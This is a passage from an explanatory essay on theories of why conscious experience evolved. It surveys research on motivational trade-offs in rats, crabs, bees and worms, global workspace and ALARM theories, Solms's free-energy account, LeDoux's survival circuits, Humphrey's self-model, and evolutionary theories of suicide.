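The hungry vole does better to go whenever the chance of attack is below 40/500, or 8%. For the vole that has just eaten, the limit is 10/500, or 2%. If the night is also cold, the vole's brain can subtract another 5 points with no new rule. Without a common scale, it might need a separate rule for every pair of needs, which for ten needs would mean 45 rules instead of ten conversions to one scale. The scale helps the vole only if the points roughly match the effects on survival and breeding, so selection would shape them.

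*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reviews experiments in which Cabanac tested the idea on rats. Rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food ate fewer but larger meals. In a later experiment, Balasko and Cabanac varied both the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink at the end of it. Thirsty rats drank a little more with each rise in either one, and the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination they had not yet tried. This gradual pattern suggests that the rats were weighing temperature against sweetness. If they had stopped caring about sweetness below some temperature, the amount they drank would have dropped suddenly.

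*Levels of Valence* describes similar work with people. Volunteers walked on a treadmill and rated the discomfort in their chests and legs. In another session, they could adjust the speed at various slopes, or the slope at various speeds, and their choices matched the sum of their earlier ratings. How long people would hold a painful position could also be predicted from their pain and the money offered. Reported feelings predicted choices in these experiments, as Cabanac expected, but a single unfelt brain signal could produce both the ratings and the choices.

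In *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022), the philosopher Veit uses the common currency to explain why experience arose when it did. Every organism has to divide its time and resources between growing, staying safe and breeding, compromises that biologists call life-history trade-offs. Animals with more complex bodies have more possible actions and so more trade-offs to manage. For example, an animal that chooses between two actions at each of ten moments has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible courses of action. With six actions, it has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Even biologists who model such decisions have to restrict the options, because the full calculation becomes impossible.

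Veit calls this pathological complexity, because he thinks that only an animal's life-history trade-offs can show which variations in its traits are healthy and which pathological. He proposes to measure it by counting the parameters and constraints in a mathematical model of the animal's life. Complex animals had appeared before the Cambrian, in the Avalon explosion, and Veit attributes their extinction to a failure to cope with this complexity. He thinks Cambrian animals coped by feeling options as good or bad, which let them choose well without working through every possibility.

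This is a good reason for animals to evolve a shortcut, but some shortcuts may not require experience. Brown and Birch discuss parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in hosts such as caterpillars and must decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. Some species follow a simple rule: the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in the patch. The rule gives nearly the best result on average, apparently without the wasp finding any patch pleasant or unpleasant. To date the origin of experience from Veit's measure, we would need to know at what level of complexity such rules stop being good enough.

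### Crabs, bees and worms

Brown and Birch distinguish motivational trade-offs, in which the animal weighs its options at the time, from trade-offs that natural selection has settled in advance. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, a study of shore crabs, gives a way to tell a reflex from a choice. A reflex that pulls an animal away from harm should be the same whether the animal is hungry or full, so a response that changes with the animal's other needs must involve more than a reflex.

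Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel applied this idea to hermit crabs, which live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some kinds to others. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes how they gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, slowly increasing the voltage from a low level. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in preferred and less preferred shells, which looks like a reflex. But they moved out of the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. In a second experiment, the researchers gave ten shocks of the same voltage, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs left the less preferred shells than the preferred ones.

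Shocked crabs were also less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator, according to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*. The same paper describes fish that accept a greater risk of shock to get food or stay near a companion. Brown and Birch report that shocked crabs were readier to inspect and choose new shells for 24 hours after the shock.

In an experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, bumblebees chose between feeders with more or less sugar in the water, some of which were unpleasantly hot. When the sugar was equal, the bees overwhelmingly chose the feeder at room temperature. When the hot feeder offered much more sugar, most bees put up with the heat, and when it offered somewhat more, they were more evenly divided. A bee could feel the heat or taste the sugar only after landing, so it must have chosen where to land using what it had learned about each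 feeder. The researchers later repeated the test with empty feeders, and the bees landed in the same pattern, though only ten bees took part.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that insects and crabs are reflex machines. But the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, also makes trade-offs. It is more likely to cross a potentially harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food when the smell is strong and the barrier weak, or when it has gone a few hours without food. The neurobiologist Brembs argues in a commentary that once researchers know the circuit, the trade-off can be explained by a single inhibitory synapse, a connection through which one nerve cell makes another less active.

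Brown and Birch reply that the worm is a reason to examine more closely how each animal makes its trade-off, not to discard the evidence. The bees used memories of particular feeders to choose before they felt any heat. The worm mainly responds to what it can sense at the time, though earlier encounters with harmful substances also change how it behaves.

The more serious gap is in the research on people, because Brown and Birch doubt that anyone has tested whether people can make trade-offs equally well without awareness. Researchers have no reliable way of putting someone into an unpleasant state that the person doesn't feel, and they disagree about whether such a state is possible. So animals could compare options on a common scale, as Cabanac proposed, without that scale being pleasure. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) likewise argues that his proposal explains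 how animals choose by value but doesn't show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

### Sharing information across the brain

A bird that learns about wasps and a vole that weighs seeds against owls both need parts of the brain to exchange information. Much of the brain's work is specialised, so cells that analyse sound can register a rustle in the grass without affecting what the vole remembers or plans. Global workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed into a theory about neurons, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many of its systems to use it. If the vole's brain broadcasts the rustle in this way, the vole can compare it with past rustles, judge how dangerous it is, look for the nearest hole and drop its plan to cross the grass.

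On this theory, consciousness serves to make information in one part of the brain available to the rest. Dehaene adds that consciousness lets the brain hold information for as long as it is needed, compress it and pass the result to further stages of thought. Fitch and colleagues summarise Fitch's proposal that consciousness helps the brain learn from mistakes. When an action turns out badly, the brain has to work out which of its circuits contributed to the decision. If it broadcasts the decision and the outcome to all of them, it can assign each one its share of the credit or blame.

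The workspace theory overlaps with the account based on learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that unlimited associative learning requires an organisation very similar to a global workspace, so the two accounts may describe the same machinery, the learning account through what it lets an animal do and the workspace theory through how it works. But the workspace theory is primarily about access to information, so it explains what experience is good for only if experiencing something and broadcasting it occur together.

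The theory also leaves open when the first workspace evolved. In people, a possible sign of one is ignition, a very fast spread of activity across the cortex, but animals without a cortex may do the same job with other tissue. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness* (2025) reports that birds have a highly connected region comparable to our prefrontal cortex, and that the response of some nerve cells in crows depends on whether the crow perceived a stimulus, not just on whether the stimulus was there.

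### Alarm, alertness and awareness of oneself

In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) think the workspace theory misses the oldest kind of experience. Their ALARM theory gives experience three functions, which build on one another.

The oldest thing experience might do for an animal is raise an alarm. An animal's body normally keeps its temperature and water within safe limits by small adjustments, such as sweating. In sudden, dangerous heat, these are too slow, and escape has to take priority over everything else. Newen and Montemayor call the experience that goes with such emergencies basic arousal, and their main example is pain. They accept that the escape itself doesn't need experience. If you touch a hot stove, your hand pulls back before you feel anything.

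In their view, the benefits of pain come afterwards. Because your hand keeps hurting, you avoid using it while it heals. Pain also teaches you, from a single occasion, to avoid other things that cause pain and not only that stove.

Newen and Montemayor think that basic arousal depends on the upper brainstem and the thalamus and can occur without the cortex. Some children born without a cortex seem to show comfort and distress. Electrical stimulation of part of the thalamus woke anaesthetised macaques, and they became unconscious again when it stopped. While awake, they reacted to pain and other stimuli but couldn't do tasks that required focused attention. These cases are good evidence that an animal can be awake and responsive without a working cortex or full attention. They are evidence about experience only if the children and monkeys felt what they were reacting to, which neither could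 report.

The second function belongs to what Newen and Montemayor call general alertness, the ability to focus on one thing among several. If you see smoke while someone is talking to you, you can ignore the conversation, look for the source and learn that smoke comes from fire. General alertness also allows an animal to resist an alarm. Someone carrying a painfully hot plate may hold on to it because dropping it could burn other people. This resembles the weighing of one need against another that Cabanac describes, and Newen and Montemayor think it requires the cortex in mammals.

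The third function depends on reflexive consciousness, the awareness of one's own mental states or someone else's. Newen and Montemayor describe an experiment in which a monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among four. A correct choice earned a large reward and a wrong one earned nothing, but the monkey could decline the test and take a small reward. Monkeys declined more often after long delays, as if they knew they had forgotten. Reflexive consciousness would help with long-term planning and with managing a reputation in a group. Newen and Montemayor regard it as general alertness directed at oneself, so their theory has three functions but only two basic kinds of experience.

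To show that pain itself is useful, they would have to compare it with an unfelt signal that lasted as long and applied to as many situations. They argue that unconscious learning is too narrow to produce such a signal and typically needs more than one trial. Disputes about trace conditioning show that the limits of unconscious learning are still uncertain.

### Letting memory change what an animal wants

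Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, also thinks that experience helped animals after an action had begun. For example, the smell of food might lead an animal towards a place where something once attacked it. The animal remembers the smell with the attack, feels afraid, and the fear slows or stops it. Lacalli proposes that experience first evolved to let an individual's own past affect its motivation in this way.

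Simple conditioning can make a smell frightening, but Lacalli thinks it only replaces one fixed reaction with another. A stored memory lets the animal take a past event into account when it makes a choice. This benefits the animal because it can change its behaviour at once, whereas natural selection takes generations to change a reflex.

Lacalli admits that an unconscious mechanism could in principle make behaviour just as flexible. A full explanation of why experience evolved would identify something that it does better than any unconscious alternative, and he thinks researchers know too little about brain circuits to do this yet. He still argues that experience must have such an advantage, because animals have many distinct experiences. A lucky mutation or two might have produced one kind of experience, but hardly a whole range of smells, pains and colours unless each was useful. However,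 useless feelings could be just as varied if each were a by-product of a different useful circuit.

Lacalli writes that if experience evolved with the neocortex or its equivalent in other animals, then mammals, birds and many reptiles have it. This group is much narrower than Ginsburg and Jablonka's, although both accounts rely on memory.

### Which animals, and since when?

Most of the proposals attribute experience to rats, but they differ on trout and bees. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who studied the blindsighted monkey Helen, has one of the narrowest views. He limits experience to mammals and birds because of how he thinks sensations come to matter to an animal.

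| Proposal | What experience helps with | Which animals | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited associative learning (Jablonka and Ginsburg) | Open-ended learning | Most vertebrates, some arthropods, octopuses and their relatives | Cambrian, with separate origins |
| Common currency (Veit) | Choosing between many possible actions | Animals with complex bodies and flexible behaviour | Cambrian |
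| Global workspace | Sharing information within the brain | Any with a suitable broadcasting system, probably including birds | No fixed date |
| Basic arousal (Newen and Montemayor) | Responding to emergencies | Vertebrates at least | Early in vertebrate evolution |
| General alertness (Newen and Montemayor) | Focused learning and choice | Many mammals, and perhaps others | Later than basic arousal |
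| Memory-based motivation (Lacalli) | Correcting behaviour in the light of past events | Mammals, birds and many reptiles | With the neocortex or its equivalent |
| Humphrey's account | Making sensations matter to the animal | Mammals and birds | Well after the Cambrian |

Some of these views require experience to have evolved more than once, and Ginsburg and Jablonka's requires three origins. If only mammals and birds have experience, it must have arisen separately in each group or disappeared from the other reptiles, since birds descend from reptiles. Repeated origins can't show that experience is useful, because they also fit the by-product view.

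Fossils alone can't settle when consciousness evolved, so Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest looking at the effects that conscious animals have on other species. Stick insects, for example, resemble twigs and leaves in shape, colour and texture, and even rock gently in a breeze. Such a thorough disguise would not have evolved unless predators could perceive the whole pattern and pick out the less convincing insects. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that patterns like this first appeared in the Cambrian and are signs of consciousness. They are good evidence that some predators could make fine distinctions, but they don't show whether those predators felt anything.

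Experiments on living animals and people could do more to distinguish between the accounts. Evidence that people can learn about new, compound, neutral stimuli they never consciously perceived would count against Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker but not against the basic arousal account. The marker would also look less useful if much simpler learning needed awareness. Fitch and colleagues mention research by Lina Skora and colleagues suggesting that people need awareness even for limited kinds of learning. If the same were true of other animals, experience might extend to creatures such as sea slugs, which Ginsburg and Jablonka exclude.

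Comparing species would help to separate learning from choice. Brown and Birch write that nobody knows how closely the ability to make trade-offs correlates with trace conditioning or reversal learning. If animals that weigh needs flexibly also learned in open-ended ways, both abilities might come from a single capacity. If animals often had one ability without the other, as may be true of the nematode, the accounts based on learning and those based on a common currency would classify different animals as conscious, and they could not both be right about where experience began.

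Humphrey's limit is harder to test. Birch and colleagues predict that if experimenters could mask stimuli for bees, the bees would fail at the advanced kinds of learning but still manage the simple ones, as they expect people to do. Confirming this would show that bees process some information in a way that resembles conscious perception in people. But Humphrey already accepts that Helen could see well enough to get around without visual experience, and he calls this sort of high-level processing cognitive consciousness. He could say that the bees also process information this way without having experiences.

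## Does awareness give animals the will to survive?

If Humphrey is right that bees have no experiences, then bees find food, keep warm and avoid danger without feeling anything. Anyone who thinks that consciousness gives animals the will to survive, the last step of the popular chain, has to explain what feeling adds. They could be making any of three claims:

1. Feelings such as hunger and pain move animals to do what keeps them alive.
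2. Experience makes a creature's life matter to it.
3. Knowing that it exists and will die makes a creature want to go on living.

An animal can have feelings such as hunger, knowledge of death or a wish to go on living without having the others. A rat might look for food because it feels hungry without knowing that it will die. A person with severe depression can know that they will die and have no wish to go on living.

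### Why a planner needs something to care about

The argument from the motivational regress is an attempt to show that an animal that plans ahead must have feelings. It goes:

1. People, and perhaps other animals, choose by imagining several futures and comparing them.
2. To compare futures, a planner has to count some as better than others.
3. A future counts as better either in itself or because it leads to something else that does.
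4. If nothing counts in itself, every answer to "why does that matter?" raises the same question again, and the planner never has a reason to choose.
5. So some things must matter to the planner in themselves.
6. Natural selection could not build in one master goal, such as having as many descendants as possible, so it produced many separate signals, such as thirst, pain and loneliness.
7. These signals must press on the planner in a way that it cannot reason away, and it must treat them as its own.
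8. A planner with such signals has feelings.

Suppose a woman in a dry country is deciding whether to walk to a distant spring. She should go because she needs water, and she needs water because she would die without it. Reasoning alone can't establish why she should care about dying, since it works equally well for someone who wants to live and someone who doesn't. Thirst gives her a reason to drink that needs no further justification, because being thirsty is already bad for her.

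Her brain could instead register how much water her body has lost. Defenders of the argument reply that this would be one more fact, like the distance to the spring, and would affect her choice only if she already cared about it. A fixed rule that sent her to drink whenever her body ran low on water would get her to the spring, but it wouldn't let her plan, for example by waiting until the lions had gone.

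Step 6 is plausible. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) points out that no animal can work out its own fitness, because fitness depends on things the animal can't observe, such as the size of the next generation's gene pool. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on human motives, adds that natural selection works only through consequences that actually happen, while biologists need difficult abstract reasoning to see how a trait leads to more descendants. An early human who felt hungry would have done better than one who tried to deduce which meal would lead to the most grandchildren.

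The signals in step 7 have to be forceful, but the planner must sometimes be able to overrule them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose view Mikhalevich reports, thinks of felt valence as a command to get more, or less, of the experience. People can disobey such commands for a while. A diver can hold her breath until the urge to breathe becomes too strong to resist. By contrast, the body releases insulin without any urge, and nobody can decide to release more. Feelings therefore seem to go with needs that a decision can help to meet. We would expect this if feelings guided decisions, but also if they were by-products of the brain processes that guide them.

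Planning adds another requirement, because storing water for the dry season makes sense to the woman only if she treats next month's thirst as hers. Defenders of the argument think the many signals therefore become part of a lasting model of a self, for which things can be good or bad.

The earlier steps concern only what the signals do. Step 8 adds the claim that a creature with such signals has experience, and this claim needs the most support.

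### Why would we do anything?

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, arrive at a similar view by asking why we would do anything at all if doing it "was not doing something to us". Their answer, the phenomenal worthiness hypothesis, is that experiences have intrinsic value, meaning they are good or bad in themselves for whoever has them. In their view, people act mostly to have some experiences and avoid others.

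They compare a hospital meal with feeding through a drip. Both can provide the same nutrients, but even a bad meal has a taste, smell and texture that people care about. Similarly, you may like one wine and dislike another with the same number of calories, so your body's need for energy can't explain the preference.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which someone offers you a large reward to become a zombie. You would do everything you do now and keep all your skills and possessions, but never feel anything again. They expect most people to refuse, unless accepting would save someone they love or do some comparable good. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel makes the choice harder by replacing your present life with one that is constantly rather unpleasant. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think most people would still choose to feel.

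If they are right about these choices, people value experience very highly. But it doesn't follow that experience affects what anyone does, or that it helped our ancestors survive.

The thought experiment also causes a problem for the hypothesis. Siewert's zombie goes to work, eats dinner and avoids traffic exactly as you do, but Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry later write that zombies would have no motivation to do anything. Such a creature would not behave like you, so it wouldn't be a zombie in the usual sense. If Siewert's zombie is possible, something it doesn't feel must drive its behavior. If it isn't possible, the offer makes no sense, and people's reactions to it are weaker evidence than they seem.

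Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry have some evidence that brains evaluate things all the time. In one study, people in a scanner judged the ages of faces, houses and paintings. Their brain activity also reflected how much they liked each picture, though nobody had asked them to think about that. The people saw the pictures consciously, but this doesn't show that the evaluation itself had to be conscious, and Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry accept that not all evaluation is.

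### Feelings as a guide to the body's needs

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has a more biological account of why we feel. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) summarizes his view that feelings register the state of the body on a scale of biological value. Pleasant feelings indicate that an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing are improving, and unpleasant ones that they are getting worse. Damasio later added feelings linked to instincts such as attachment, rage and play, drawing on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's work.

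Solms, a neuropsychologist, builds on this account. He thinks researchers made consciousness more mysterious than necessary by concentrating on vision. People can see and learn without being aware of it, so it is reasonable to ask why seeing ever comes with experience. But Solms thinks this question makes no sense for feelings, because a feeling can't exist without being felt.

He argues that feelings come from the upper brainstem and nearby regions, not from the cortex. Very small injuries to the core of the brainstem can put a person in a coma. When surgeons stimulate parts of this region and the circuits connected to it, patients describe strong emotions. People who have lost frontal or insular cortex, which some theories link to emotion, still report feelings. These findings are good evidence that the brainstem plays a large part in producing feelings, but they don't show what feelings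 are for.

#### The free-energy principle

Solms explains the function of feelings with Friston's free-energy principle. Free energy here is roughly a measure of how badly an animal's expectations fit what it senses, whereas Annila uses the term for energy available to drive change.

The principle starts from the fact that living things tend to fall apart unless they do something about it. According to *Learned uncertainty*, a paper on anxiety, they survive by keeping to a small number of states in which their bodies can sustain themselves. Human body temperature, for example, stays close to 37 °C. Friston describes this as a kind of prediction, in which the body has a built-in model of the states it should be in and treats departures from them as surprising. Surprise has a precise definition:

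**surprise = −ln(p)**

Here p is the probability the model gives to what the body senses. Suppose, for illustration, that your body's model gives a probability of 0.9 to a temperature close to 37 °C and 0.001 to one close to 40 °C. The surprise is then about 0.1 at 37 °C and about 6.9 at 40 °C.

An animal usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. An animal can lower free energy by improving its model or by acting. If you are at 40 °C, learning to expect that temperature would not keep you alive for long, so you move into the shade.

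The principle doesn't explain feeling by itself. Solms says it applies only to systems that have a boundary, a way to register what happens outside and a way to act in response. A bacterium has all three. Solms accepts that the principle concerns what any living thing requires, but he doesn't think all living things are conscious. Even in people, the body regulates blood pressure without any feeling.

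#### Why some needs are felt

Solms, who sums up consciousness as "felt uncertainty", proposes that animals need feelings in situations they can't predict. An animal asleep in its burrow breathes automatically, but if the entrance collapses, no reflex can determine which way it should dig. According to Solms, a feeling such as breathlessness makes air more urgent than food or warmth, since an animal can't attend to every need at once. The feeling also guides the digging, because it eases when the animal digs towards fresher air and worsens when it digs the wrong way. The animal can therefore choose well in a situation that none of its ancestors faced, and remember what it learned.

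The proposal explains why we feel short of breath but don't feel our blood pressure. Solms concedes that an unfelt signal could conceivably do the same job, but replies that animals could conceivably move without legs, and vertebrates such as horses use legs anyway. This is a fair reply to the claim that feeling can't have a function unless nothing else could perform it. But we can watch a horse's legs push against the ground, and nobody has yet separated the feeling of breathlessness from the brain activity that goes with it to see which one guides the digging.

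### Bacteria, survival circuits and fear

The main objection to the claim that feeling gives animals the will to survive is that organisms protected themselves long before any could feel. *Bacteria use exogenous peptidoglycan as a danger signal to trigger biofilm formation* describes an example in *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera. When viruses or other dangers burst nearby cells, the surviving bacteria detect pieces of the broken cell walls and gather into a biofilm, a layer of cells in a sticky coating. This lets them respond to a threat before it reaches them. Plants defend themselves too. Tobacco, for example, makes more nicotine when insects damage its leaves.

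Most people who think feeling is useful agree that bacteria and plants don't feel. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry write that food has value for a bacterium, and that the bacterium has mechanisms for finding it but doesn't care about it. They therefore need to show that caring helps animals do something these mechanisms can't.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux makes the objection harder to answer, because he applies it to humans. He spent much of his career studying how rats learn about danger, typically by playing a tone just before a mild shock until the rats froze at the tone alone. He and others traced the circuit responsible through the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022), he rejects the conclusion many people drew, that the amygdala produces fear. He thinks that information about a threat goes both to the amygdala,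 which controls freezing, heart rate and similar responses, and to circuits in the cortex, which help to produce the conscious feeling of fear. On this view, even when you freeze and feel afraid at the same moment, the fear doesn't make you freeze.

His evidence comes from people, who can report what they feel. When researchers show them a threatening picture too briefly for them to notice it, their amygdala and body respond, but they report no fear, even when pressed. Some people with a damaged amygdala can still feel fear.

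LeDoux calls the first route a defensive survival circuit, and suggests researchers say "threat conditioning" instead of "fear conditioning". He thinks such circuits are far older than conscious fear. Lampreys, whose ancestors split off early from those of other living vertebrates, have a forebrain very similar to ours. Flies have no amygdala, but they have circuits that make them freeze. LeDoux suspects the ability to detect and respond to danger may go back to the beginning of life.

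LeDoux and Solms disagree about where feelings come from. Solms locates them in the brainstem, while LeDoux credits the cortex with conscious fear. The patients with a damaged amygdala don't settle this, because the amygdala isn't part of the brainstem. The experiments with unnoticed pictures are more relevant to what feeling does. They are good evidence that some defensive responses don't need felt fear, but these responses are brief. Nobody has shown that a threat a person never consciously notices can make them spend the next month planning how to avoid it.

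Conscious fear could still be useful for that kind of planning. Someone who freezes when a car nearly hits them may choose a different route to work for weeks, and the memory of being afraid may be part of the reason. LeDoux also thinks subjective experience matters, and he blames its neglect for the limited success of treatments for anxiety and other mental disorders.

### Could an unfelt signal end the regress?

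LeDoux's survival circuits do much of what the regress argument requires of a feeling. *The risks of unconcern*, a paper on people who are unusually insensitive to threats, quotes his list of the circuits' effects. An active circuit gives some responses priority over others, directs attention to whatever is relevant, engages the brain's motivational systems, and leads the animal to learn and form memories. LeDoux doesn't think any of this requires conscious fear.

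A chess program is an even simpler case. It scores possible future positions and picks a move that leads to a good one, and it works without any account of why winning matters. The regress in step 4 is a problem only for a planner that must have a reason for every goal before it can act. Defenders of the argument reply that a programmer gave the chess program one overall goal, whereas natural selection had to build on separate drives that often conflict.

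But an animal doesn't have to feel its separate drives either. It could compare them on a common scale whether or not it felt them, like the vole that weighs seeds against the risk of owls.

People, unlike voles, question their own goals, so they need signals that they can't argue themselves out of. A defender might conclude that these signals must be felt, but an unfelt signal can also be immune to argument. For example, you can't stop your pupils from widening in the dark by reasoning. A human brain could in principle contain an unfelt signal that made every plan leading to water more attractive, however clever the objections to drinking.

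Perhaps the signal also has to matter to the planner, not just push it in one direction. The argument then depends on what "matter" means. If it means that the planner treats the signal as a final reason, makes long-term plans around it and overrides it only for something more important, the planner could do all that without feeling the signal. If it means that the planner feels the signal as good or bad, step 5 assumes what step 8 is supposed to establish.

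Moncoucy and colleagues accept that unconscious systems could signal value in this way, but they think this is only a logical possibility, since the animals that evolved on Earth signal value by feeling. They may be right, but this claim about the history of life needs evidence about animals, and the regress argument shows only that a planner needs some final goals.

### Surviving and wanting to survive

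The bacterium, the vole and the woman walking to the spring all act in ways that help keep them alive. Only a person clearly wishes to live, though all three are easily described as having a will to survive.

| What the creature does | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in ways that keep it alive | Cholera bacteria form a biofilm | A way to detect threats and respond to them |
| Wants things that keep it alive | A thirsty rat looks for water | Some inner state that makes water a goal, felt or unfelt |
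| Wants to stay alive | A patient has an operation in order to live longer | Some idea of its own future and of death |

A thirsty rat wants water, but we have no reason to suppose that it wants to survive, just as people who want sex don't necessarily want children. Both desires exist because of their effects on past generations, which the animal doesn't need to know about. Moncoucy and colleagues similarly argue that pleasant and unpleasant feelings in general can guide an animal well even if it has no idea how they affect its survival.

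So even if hunger, thirst and pain all work by being felt, an animal could have all three and no will to survive as such. It would have wants that together usually keep it alive, but it would need something more for its life as a whole to matter to it.

### How a life could come to matter

Humphrey proposes that experience gave animals a self, and that this self then mattered to them. In Humphrey (2025), *Phenomenal consciousness*, he imagines how this could have happened in small steps:

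1. An amoeba-like animal floating in the sea reacts to whatever touches it. It wriggles in one way when red light falls on it and in another way when it meets salt. Natural selection shapes each reaction to suit the effect on the animal, so the reaction is a kind of evaluation.
2. As nervous systems evolve, a central brain takes control of these reactions.
3. The brain begins to keep a copy of the commands that it sends. By monitoring what it is doing about the salt, the animal can keep track of what the salt is doing to it.
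4. Later, wriggling stops being useful, but the animal still benefits from keeping track. The commands no longer reach the muscles. They go instead to the part of the brain that maps the body, so the reaction becomes private.
5. The commands now affect the same areas that set them off. This creates a loop, in which activity can circulate for a while and settle into a complex, stable pattern.
6. The animal interprets this pattern as a sensation with a vivid quality, such as the redness of red, and it has a sense of being the one whose sensation it is.

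Humphrey thinks the last change could have happened fairly quickly, perhaps within a few hundred generations, because a loop either settles into such a pattern or doesn't. Once it did, our ancestors would have begun to matter to themselves in a new way. They would have realised that others of their species had selves too, and could have used their own feelings to work out what others were feeling.

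Humphrey limits this to mammals and birds partly because they are warm-blooded. Nerve signals travel about 5% faster for each extra degree, so warming a brain from 15 °C to 37 °C would make them travel nearly three times as fast (1.05²² ≈ 2.9). Faster signals would make it easier for activity to keep circulating in a loop. Warm-blooded animals could also be active at night and in winter, and he thinks this independence made a strong sense of self more useful.

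Humphrey calls his sequence of steps a "try-on" and expects it to be only partly right. His evidence that sensations create the self comes mainly from patients with blindsight, who don't regard their remaining visual ability as their own. He infers that a person who lost every kind of sensation would lose their sense of self altogether. That is a lot to infer from the loss of one kind of sensation, especially since these patients can still feel their bodies.

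*Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* discusses a simpler reason to think that experience makes a life matter. On this view, experiences that feel good or bad give a creature interests, because what is good for someone must have some connection with what they would find attractive. But this claim is about what is good or bad for the creature, and could be true even if feelings had no effect on behaviour.

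Humphrey's argument also depends on animals with a self that matters to them leaving more descendants. He suggests looking for animals that seek out sensations for their own sake, treat others as having selves and share their feelings. He thinks chimpanzees, dogs and parrots do these things, while lobsters, lizards and frogs do not. These behaviors are reasonable signs of a rich mental life, but they don't show whether a rich mental life helps an animal survive.

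Humphrey's theory also weakens the more basic claim that feelings move animals to meet their needs. If frogs feel nothing, they catch insects without feeling hunger and avoid injury without feeling pain. Humphrey suggests that if scientists altered an octopus's genes to make it conscious, it would survive no better, and the new genes would soon disappear. Solms, who traces feelings to the brainstem, thinks the elemental form of consciousness is very primitive. If Humphrey is right, most animals have no felt will to survive and do well without one. Solms's view allows that feelings may have helped early vertebrates survive, but a sense that one's own life matters could have come much later.

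### Does knowing about death make people want to live?

The regress argument gives a reason to doubt that awareness of death could create a wish to live. A planner that cared about nothing would have no more use for the fact that it will die than for any other fact. That fact can motivate someone who already cares about something death would end, such as seeing their children grow up. Knowing it may lead them to stop smoking or make a will, because they can look further ahead than hunger and pain would prompt them to. But the wish to live, or at least the things that make it up, came before the knowledge.

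People who are suffering may respond very differently to the knowledge of death. Swanepoel and Soper (2025), in *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, propose a "pain–brain" theory, which holds that pain, including emotional pain, evolved to make animals act to end it. According to the theory, humans also became intelligent enough to understand that death would end pain permanently, which most people grasp by their teens. Other animals feel pain without this understanding, so they only try to escape or relieve it. Humphrey similarly argued in a 2018 essay that suicide became a danger to our ancestors once they understood that death ends suffering.

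Nearly every adult has known pain and understands death, yet most never attempt suicide. Swanepoel and Soper think that humans must therefore have evolved defences against it, and that the symptoms of some mental disorders may be among them. Abed and St John-Smith (2025), in *Evolution and suicide*, call the pain–brain theory the most persuasive evolutionary account of suicide, but they question the claim about mental disorders. The rest of the theory doesn't depend on that claim, because people's attachments to one another, their hopes and their fear of dying could also keep them from suicide.

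Ajit Varki, a physician, and Danny Brower, a geneticist, proposed that awareness of death was dangerous for the opposite reason. They suggested that an animal that fully understood the minds of others would see others die and realise that it would die too. This dread would stop it from taking the risks of finding food and competing for mates, so it would leave fewer descendants. In their account, our ancestors got past this barrier because they evolved the ability to deny their own mortality at about the same time as they came to understand it.

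This theory would be hard to test, because dread and denial leave no fossils. Dread might also have been useful if people who feared death took better care of themselves and their children. Still, if either theory is right, understanding death endangered our ancestors, and they survived because of feelings and habits of mind that limited the danger.

These theories count heavily against the claim that knowing about death is enough to produce a will to live, but much less against the claim that feelings help animals survive. Pain prompts people to rest injured limbs and leave burning buildings far more often than it leads to suicide, so selection could still have favoured it. Suicide is also compatible with the claim that experience makes a creature's life matter to it, because someone in despair may care intensely about what they feel. But that is different from caring about staying alive,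 and the two usually go together only because life usually offers experiences worth having.

Some researchers have looked for an evolutionary benefit in suicide. Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich (2013), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide*, review the ideas that a death could have helped relatives who carried the same genes and that attempts could serve as an honest signal of need. Chatterjee and Rai (2021), in *Choosing Death Over Survival*, object that theories of suicide have concentrated on benefits to surviving relatives and neglected the mechanisms that lead a person to act. If the pain–brain theory is right, suicide may have no evolutionary benefit.

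Aubin and colleagues also discuss *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that makes infected rodents attracted to cats. An infected rodent approaches its predator, presumably without any idea of dying. So an animal's motives can work against its survival even when it has no awareness of death.

### Acting against one's own survival

Moncoucy and colleagues start from Dennett's question of how creatures went from doing things for reasons to having reasons of their own. A plant grows towards the light for a reason, but it doesn't have that reason itself. They think feelings brought about the change. At first, feelings were rough signs of what was good or bad for survival and reproduction. Then animals began to pursue pleasant feelings for their own sake, whether or not these still went with anything useful.

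Moncoucy and colleagues use sugar as their main example. Sweetness probably became pleasant because sugary foods gave our ancestors energy when energy was hard to find. Now that sugar is plentiful, people who eat for the pleasure of sweetness can damage their health. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, which says that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. The same applies to BASE jumping, which means parachuting from cliffs and buildings. People do it for the thrill, which they value more than the safety that fear would normally protect.

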